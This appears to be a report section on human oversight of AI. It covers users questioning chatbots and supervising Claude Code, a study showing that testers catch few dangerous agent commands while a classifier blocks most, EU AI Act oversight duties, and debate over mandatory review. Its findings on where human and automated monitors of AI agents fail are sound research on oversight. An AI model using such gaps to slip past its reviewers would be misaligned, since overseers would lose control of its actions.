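Records of real use can supplement experiments with planted errors by showing how often people question AI in their own work. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied users' replies to chatbots in nearly 100,000 conversations, which users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. An AI classifier sorted the replies, of which 368,644 responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

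Most of this questioning came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, over 70% of those replies contained checks or challenges. Conversations about technical help and information were more likely to be in this group than those about writing.

The chatbots' answers were often difficult to check. About 32% appealed to an authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The detector for such appeals produced false alarms, so Biswas and Lin estimate that the true ratio of appeals to web addresses was between 10 and 20 to one. The records were also missing some of the sources that users originally saw.

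The 28.7% figure does not measure how often people check answers, because the researchers counted someone who looked up an answer elsewhere and then continued the conversation as having accepted it. They also left out answers with no reply, including the last answer in a conversation, which may be the one the user acted on. Because they did not know which answers were wrong, they could not tell whether users challenged wrong answers and accepted right ones or did the reverse.

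Coding agents leave more detailed records because users can approve or stop their actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

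Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions may not reflect closer attention. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different at the start from those who gave up early. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

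The records can't show whether a user who let the agent run was watching it, or how many errors she missed. They cover one company's products, and the company's own model classified the tasks and the reasons for interrupting.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may be clicking without reading, or nearly all the requests may be harmless. To measure how often people miss dangerous actions, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automatic classifier that reviews the agent's commands blocked 89% of the same commands.

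Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have become tired, or they may have come to expect harmless requests after seeing so many in a row.

The test probably understates how careful people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. It was also a company's test of its own product, and its figures don't show how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which is the f in the condition for useful review. The result therefore shows that the classifier catches more dangers, but not that it makes fewer mistakes overall.

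Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have made little difference in this test. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

People look more closely at other requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They know what they want the software to do, so they have independent evidence about whether a plan is good. But judging whether one line of code will delete the wrong files takes technical knowledge and attention, and the user may have to do it dozens of times a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

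### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system automatically or too much (automation bias), particularly when it makes recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

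These rules cover skill and authority directly. They cover time and independent evidence in less detail, except for systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify such an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Both verifiers may still make the same mistake if they see the system's match first.

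Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, participants instructed to stay cautious switched to wrong advice about as often as everyone else. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer could provide all the right controls to a reviewer who almost never uses them well.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, without changing the duties on human oversight. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026)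 that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Developers could at least use that time to test whether their oversight procedures work.

### Does mandatory review give false assurance?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human review can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also concluded that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and for the agencies and vendors responsible to avoid blame for the results.

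Suppose an agency is considering a program that wrongly refuses benefits to one eligible person in ten. Officials who might reject the program on its own may approve it if they can say that a caseworker makes every final decision. If she has two minutes per case and corrects one error in five, the agency would still wrongly refuse 8% of eligible people, and she would look responsible for those refusals.

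Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a chance to review that case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

One reason to require human review, even if it does not raise average accuracy, is accountability. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI had invented. The threat of a sanction gives other lawyers a reason to check their citations, which they have the skill and authority to do. It would be much less fair to punish a caseworker who has two minutes per case, because she lacks the means to do better. Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Accountability is therefore a convincing reason for human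 review only when the person held responsible has real control.

Review also lets people contest decisions about them. Someone refused a benefit may know a decisive fact that the program lacks, such as a job loss last week, and needs an official who can listen and change the decision. Appeals can also make review more accurate when a larger share of the appealed decisions is wrong. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and 12 of those 20 claimants appeal, along with 40 whose claims were rightly refused. The reviewer from the earlier example would correct six of the wrong refusals and overturn about one correct refusal.

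But the other eight people get nothing. They may not know that a program was involved, or may be too ill or busy to appeal. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour. A right to contest a decision is a reason to have reviewers available, and is compatible with Green's doubts about having a person review every recommendation.

The third reply is that reviewers can detect systematic failure, even if they are poor judges of individual cases. Suppose the reviewer in the first example independently judges 200 random cases a month. If the program is wrong 2% of the time, she will correct about two errors and overturn about six right recommendations, so she will disagree with it about eight times. If a fault raises the error rate to 10%, she will disagree about 15 times. Many of her disagreements will still be mistakes, but the increase is large enough for the hospital to investigate.

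Having a person review a sample of cases works only if she judges them before seeing the program's answers and somebody counts the disagreements. The chess players whose AI suddenly got worse mostly followed its bad suggestions at first, so reviewers who see the program's answers may miss a sudden decline, when a warning is most valuable. An agency can let the program's decisions in the sampled cases stand and use the reviewer's judgments only to monitor the program, looking more closely at the cases where the two disagree.
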